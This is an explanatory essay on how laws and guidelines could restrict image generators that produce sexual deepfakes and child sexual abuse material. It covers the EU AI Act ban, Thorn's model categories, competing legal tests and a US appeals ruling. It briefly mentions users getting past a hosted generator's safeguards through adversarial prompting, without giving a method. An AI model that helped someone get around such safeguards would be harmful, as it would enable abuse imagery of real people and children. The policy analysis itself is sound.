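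The developer of the base model is also usually easier to find than the person who stripped the safeguards, who may be anonymous or abroad. Holding that person liable is fair, but in many cases no one will end up paying.

### Objections from the other side

A stricter law could ban any system capable of producing the prohibited material, whatever its safeguards. An inspector could then establish a breach by getting the system to produce one such image, without having to argue about what was reasonable or foreseeable. Developers could not defend themselves with safeguards that looked good only on paper. The law would also reflect the position of the person in the picture, to whom it makes no difference how hard the provider tried.

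Capability is a matter of degree. Nearly every good image generator could probably produce such an image with enough attempts or some fine-tuning, so a ban on capability would need a threshold for how many attempts or how much modification to allow. Choosing that threshold would raise most of the same questions as deciding which safeguards are "reasonable" does now.

Shultz and colleagues want stricter rules but don't go so far. They recommend that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which lead visitors to nudification tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. Only eight members were shown outright in manipulated images. Another 22 were the subjects of gateway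 pages, which linked to AI tools.

Article 5 doesn't cover those 22 cases, because a page of links isn't an AI system and its owner is neither a provider nor a deployer. Yet the page may do as much as the tool to get a fake made of a particular woman. Shultz and colleagues propose to reach such businesses through the companies they depend on. App stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars would have to check whom they serve, and could be liable for failing to prevent abuse.

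Another objection is that "reasonable and adequate" is too vague for a law with fines of this size. The same provision also relies on "foreseeable", "reproducible", "reliably" and "significant", without setting a numerical threshold for any of them. A large company can pay lawyers and testers to build a defence, but a small developer may have to guess what the law requires, and may withdraw a harmless product to be safe.

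A fixed standard would have its own problems. If the law permitted, say, one failure in a thousand prompts, a provider could pass by choosing easy prompts. The threshold would also go out of date. Courts have long applied standards of reasonable care to doctors and manufacturers, and these became clearer as cases accumulated. But safeguards for image generators are changing quickly, so early rulings may concern techniques that nobody uses any more.

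### The draft guidelines and the first weeks of enforcement

Commission guidelines could remove some of the uncertainty. The Commission published a draft on 2 December, the day the bans began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the draft adds to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Its wording may change after the consultation, so providers have to comply for at least five weeks without settled guidance. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts. They will be most useful to open-weight developers if they give examples of modifications that are and aren't significant.

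The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok on X fits both categories. National authorities are responsible for small nudification apps that run on someone else's open-weight model. But the week before the bans took effect, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often offshore, so these gaps affect the national authorities, which have the most to enforce.

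The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU who offer their systems there, whereas the British offence for adult images does not always reach providers abroad. Collecting a fine from an anonymous operator on another continent is harder, so the European Commission has also turned to the companies through which people find these apps. According to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps are available or spreading on their services and what they have done about it. People affected by a prohibited system can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

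## Which test should decide that a model is restricted

The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted a generator for, and the EU's ban depends mostly on whether the provider took adequate precautions. In February 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human proposed starting instead from what the model can produce. They did so in Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a response to a request for comments on AI safety from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

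### Thorn's categories

The proposal has two main categories, and the second has three subdivisions:

| Category | The model | Before a site hosts it | If a site already hosts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can't generate CSAM | No restriction | No restriction |
| 2a | Can generate CSAM when explicitly prompted | Host only after the developer adds mitigations; if that is impractical, allow use on the site but no downloads | Remove until mitigated, or end downloads |
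| 2b | Generates CSAM inadvertently, without explicit prompting | Same as 2a | Same as 2a |
| 2c | Someone optimised it specifically to generate CSAM | Never host | Remove permanently |

These recommendations have no legal force. They also apply to adapters, which Thorn counts among the models that people share. For category 2c, Thorn recommends that sites compare their files with the fingerprints of known models and that search engines remove links. Thorn keeps a list of fingerprints for all three subdivisions but warns that it is incomplete.

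Sites have the same duties for 2a and 2b, although a 2b model also endangers people who never wanted such images. Adversarial prompting fits neither definition well. A user who deliberately gets CSAM with innocent-sounding words hasn't prompted the model explicitly, but the result is hardly inadvertent.

The fuller paper that followed, *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, recognises that sites hosting other people's models often can't test them. Thorn recommends that these sites require developers to answer questions about child safety in the model card, a short document describing the model. The questions include whether the training data mixes adults and children, how the developer scanned it for CSAM, and whether the model is incapable of producing such material. Answering them may help honest developers find problems, but someone uploading a 2c adapter has a strong incentive to lie.

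### Why "capable" is hard to apply

Suppose a model produces a prohibited image in response to 22% of prompts, roughly the rate for one of Creţu's filtered models. A regulator might call a model capable if a tester is more likely than not to get such an image. By that test, this model would not count as capable if the tester tried one prompt, but it would if the tester tried three, because the chance rises to 1 − 0.78³, or 53%. In the fuller paper, Thorn describes the categories as a hierarchy of "propensity", which suggests a tendency more than an ability, but doesn't set a rate or a number of attempts.

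Later training causes a bigger problem. Before Creţu's team fine-tuned the generator on Sprigatito, it couldn't draw the character at all. If "capable" refers to the model as released, less than an hour of fine-tuning may move a model from category 1 to category 2. If it includes what fine-tuning could add, category 1 will contain hardly any good open-weight generators.

An adapter can't generate images without a base model, so on a literal reading, even one trained to produce CSAM "can't generate CSAM". A tester has to attach it to a base model, and the result may depend on which one. According to Thorn, offenders also merge complete models, combining those intended to depict children with those intended for adult pornography. Each original could pass a test that the merged model would fail, so Thorn suggests that developers of merging software try to block such combinations.

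Since testers usually can't generate CSAM lawfully, the submission to NIST suggests "propensity testing" instead. The tester checks separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including content showing a specific person, and whether it can depict children. If it does both well and is good at combining things it learned separately, it may be able to produce CSAM. This avoids making an illegal image, but the final inference is a guess, because Sethi's experiments with shapes showed that success with one pair of concepts doesn't guarantee success with another. An image editor could also pass the test because it can't draw a child, even though it can alter an uploaded photograph of one.

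Thorn also suggests connecting a generator directly to a CSAM classifier, which would return a score without displaying the image. As with Gaussian probing, a tester would still need legal advice. Thorn has a set of prompts known to produce CSAM from particular models. These can help show that a model belongs in category 2, but Thorn warns that a clean result doesn't assure that it falls outside the category.

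### What each test requires and where it fails

An advantage of a capability test is that nobody has to prove what the developer or user intended. The strongest evidence is a prohibited image that the model produced, and other evidence is much weaker. The main danger is restricting too much, because the same abilities that make a general-purpose generator useful can also enable abuse. The test can also clear a dangerous model if the tester stops too early.

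Thorn's category 2c is essentially a purpose test, because a model belongs there only if someone optimised it for abuse. Such a test requires evidence from outside the model file, such as messages or advertisements, so it fails when the maker left no records. It exempts ordinary developers, but also careless ones. The brief for Budd and colleagues separates a model's capability from its intent, though the intent is the maker's. A summary from Partnership on AI combines the two when it urges sites to remove "models trained or capable of creating CSAM".

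A test based on training data requires the images themselves, the maker's records, or an inference from the weights, which may wrongly flag a model. It can also restrict a model that nobody built for abuse. Partnership on AI published Thorn's case study of an open-weight generator that well-meaning developers released in October 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported CSAM in its training data, and the nonprofit that had published the dataset temporarily withdrew it. A strict version of the test would restrict that generator and perhaps every harmless adapter and merged model based on it.

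The amount of unlawful material would matter under a more lenient rule. Unlawful images might make up only 500 of a model's 2 billion training images, or one in 4 million, but all of the images used to train an adapter. Removing the 500 might make little difference to what the model can draw, but a developer should remove them anyway because they show the abuse of real children. The test also misses models that can produce unlawful images after training only on lawful ones.

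Under a safeguards test, a regulator needs failure rates for the whole system and records of how the provider handled reports of misuse. A small developer with a fairly safe model may fail because it can't afford the testing, while a large company may pass even though its model occasionally produces prohibited images. If the model's weights are open, the regulator also has to decide how much credit to give for safeguards that users can remove.

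A test based on the user's conduct is the easiest to apply fairly once investigators have the prompts, account logs or images. It also leaves harmless users and developers alone. But by the time an image exists, the harm may already have begun, and people who generate images on their own computers leave no logs with a provider. The test also does not stop someone from selling the same adapter to others.

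### Five models compared

In this hypothetical comparison, the base model can depict nudity and children, its training data contained no CSAM, and the person in the private photographs is an adult. The hosted generator's training data was also lawful, but its user obtained an unlawful image. "Yes" means that the test would restrict the model or, in the last column, that the user would face legal action.

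| Model | Capability | Purpose or adaptation | Training data | Safeguards | User's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered open-weight base model | Yes | No | No | If the developer took too few precautions | Only if someone misuses it |
| The same model, personalised on ordinary private photographs of one person | Yes | Only if the maker intended abuse | No | If someone supplies it without adequate precautions | Only if someone misuses it |
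| Adapter trained on unlawful images | Yes, once attached to a suitable base model | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes, if anyone supplies it | Yes, for holding the training images |
| Hosted generator whose safeguards a user got past | Yes | No | No | Depends on the effort needed and the provider's response | Yes |
| Lawful adult-content model | If it can also depict children or real people who haven't agreed | No | No | If nothing prevents those uses | Only if someone misuses it |

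The adapter trained on unlawful images is the only model that every test would restrict, so it is the easiest case for a criminal ban. The choice of test matters most for the base model. Under Thorn's recommendations, a developer who can't adequately mitigate its abilities should allow only hosted use. Applied strictly, this rule could end open-weight releases of the most capable image generators. Supporters can reply that the precaution has to come first because nobody can recall a download. But artists and researchers would lose access to the weights, while offenders could keep using older copies. A safeguards test is a compromise because it requires the developer to reduce the danger before release, but not eliminate it.

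Personalised models are the hardest to classify, because a model made for portraits and one made for fake nudes can be nearly identical files. Only the purpose and conduct tests distinguish them, and both depend on evidence that may not exist until someone makes or shares an image. A site that hosts personalised models could check whether the person in the photographs agreed to the model. This would catch a model made from a former partner's holiday pictures without consent, whatever the uploader claimed it was for. It would also block some satire, and it would not affect models that never leave their makers' computers.

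One successful prompt shows that the hosted generator can produce an unlawful image, but it is weak evidence that the provider was careless. Thorn recommends responding to such failures at the level of the model as well as the user's account, for example by adding a rule that blocks the prompt and its variants. After retraining, the developer should check that the same request no longer works. This is a sensible minimum, though a determined user will reword the request.

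The disagreement over the adult-content model is about what else it can draw. A developer could have trained it only on images of consenting adults, for the lawful purpose of helping performers make pictures of themselves. Following Thorn's advice to keep children out of such training data would help. Thorn also advises keeping adult sexual content out of the training data for software that makes people look younger. It cautions that what counts as pornographic depends heavily on context, and that assessments that ignore context can worsen discrimination against marginalised groups.

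The consequences of a mistake should affect the choice of test. Thorn's categories determine whether a site offers a file, so a mistake may mean that a developer gets fewer downloads. Someone convicted of a possession offence can go to prison, which is a good reason for the offence to require proof of purpose. A capability test is better suited to deciding which models need safeguards or closer examination.

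### When the image itself may be lawful

Every test except the one based on training data depends on which outputs are unlawful, and that varies by country and sometimes by what a person does with the image. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled on 25 August 2026 that the government couldn't prosecute Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, because no real child appeared in them.

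The case began in 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg made them on a laptop with a modified open-weight generator. They charged him with producing and distributing obscene images, transferring them to a minor, and possessing them. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, which a lower court had dismissed under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

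The judges had to reconcile four Supreme Court decisions:

| Decision | What it established |
|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | The government can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | States can ban the distribution of sexual images of real children, even if the images aren't obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | States can also ban possession of those images at home |
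| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | The reasons for those bans don't extend to images made without real children |

In 2003 Congress responded to the last decision by banning obscene images of children, whether or not the children are real. The images in Anderegg's case were allegedly obscene, showed no real child and were kept at home. The Supreme Court had never considered that combination, and the Seventh Circuit decided that *Stanley* applied.

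The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that viewing them might normalise abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images. It also argued that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a real image is real. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. That decision left room for evidence of "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the judges said the government had only repeated its old arguments.

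The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In one US Sentencing Commission study, 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This doesn't show that the images caused the conduct, and people who were caught and sentenced may not represent everyone who views such material.

The ruling covers only possession at home, and the government conceded that no real child appears in the images. The judges noted that the Supreme Court treats altered pictures of real children differently. The charges of production, distribution and transfer remain, and the decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a challenge from a defendant with obscene anime images, because the First Amendment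 doesn't protect obscene images even if the children are fictional. That case concerned the provision behind Anderegg's production and distribution charges, so the two rulings don't directly conflict.

The Seventh Circuit also ruled only on images, not on whether a legislature could ban the software. If Congress copied the British offence of possessing a generator, a defendant in Wisconsin might argue that the model produces only pictures that people have a right to keep at home. Prosecutors could answer that a right to keep a picture doesn't include a right to make it. The production charge against Anderegg is consistent with that answer, but the appeals court didn't have to decide the point. The same model could be much easier to restrict in Britain and the EU, because their definitions include wholly synthetic images. If the model produced images of a known victim, the defendant's argument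 would fail in the United States too.

Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the case shows the need for such guidance. The two judges raised a point that the government had not. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset, so demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real abuse images to train on. If so, the reasons for banning possession in *Osborne* might apply even when the image shows no real person.

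Images that a developer collected by accident are weak evidence of such demand. Deliberate fine-tuning on abuse images by offenders is better evidence, but prosecutors would still have to show that it encourages new abuse or trade in real images, since offenders can reuse old ones. The two judges found too little in the record to settle the question. If a later court accepts the argument, the right to keep an image of a fictional child at home could depend on the training data of the model that made it.
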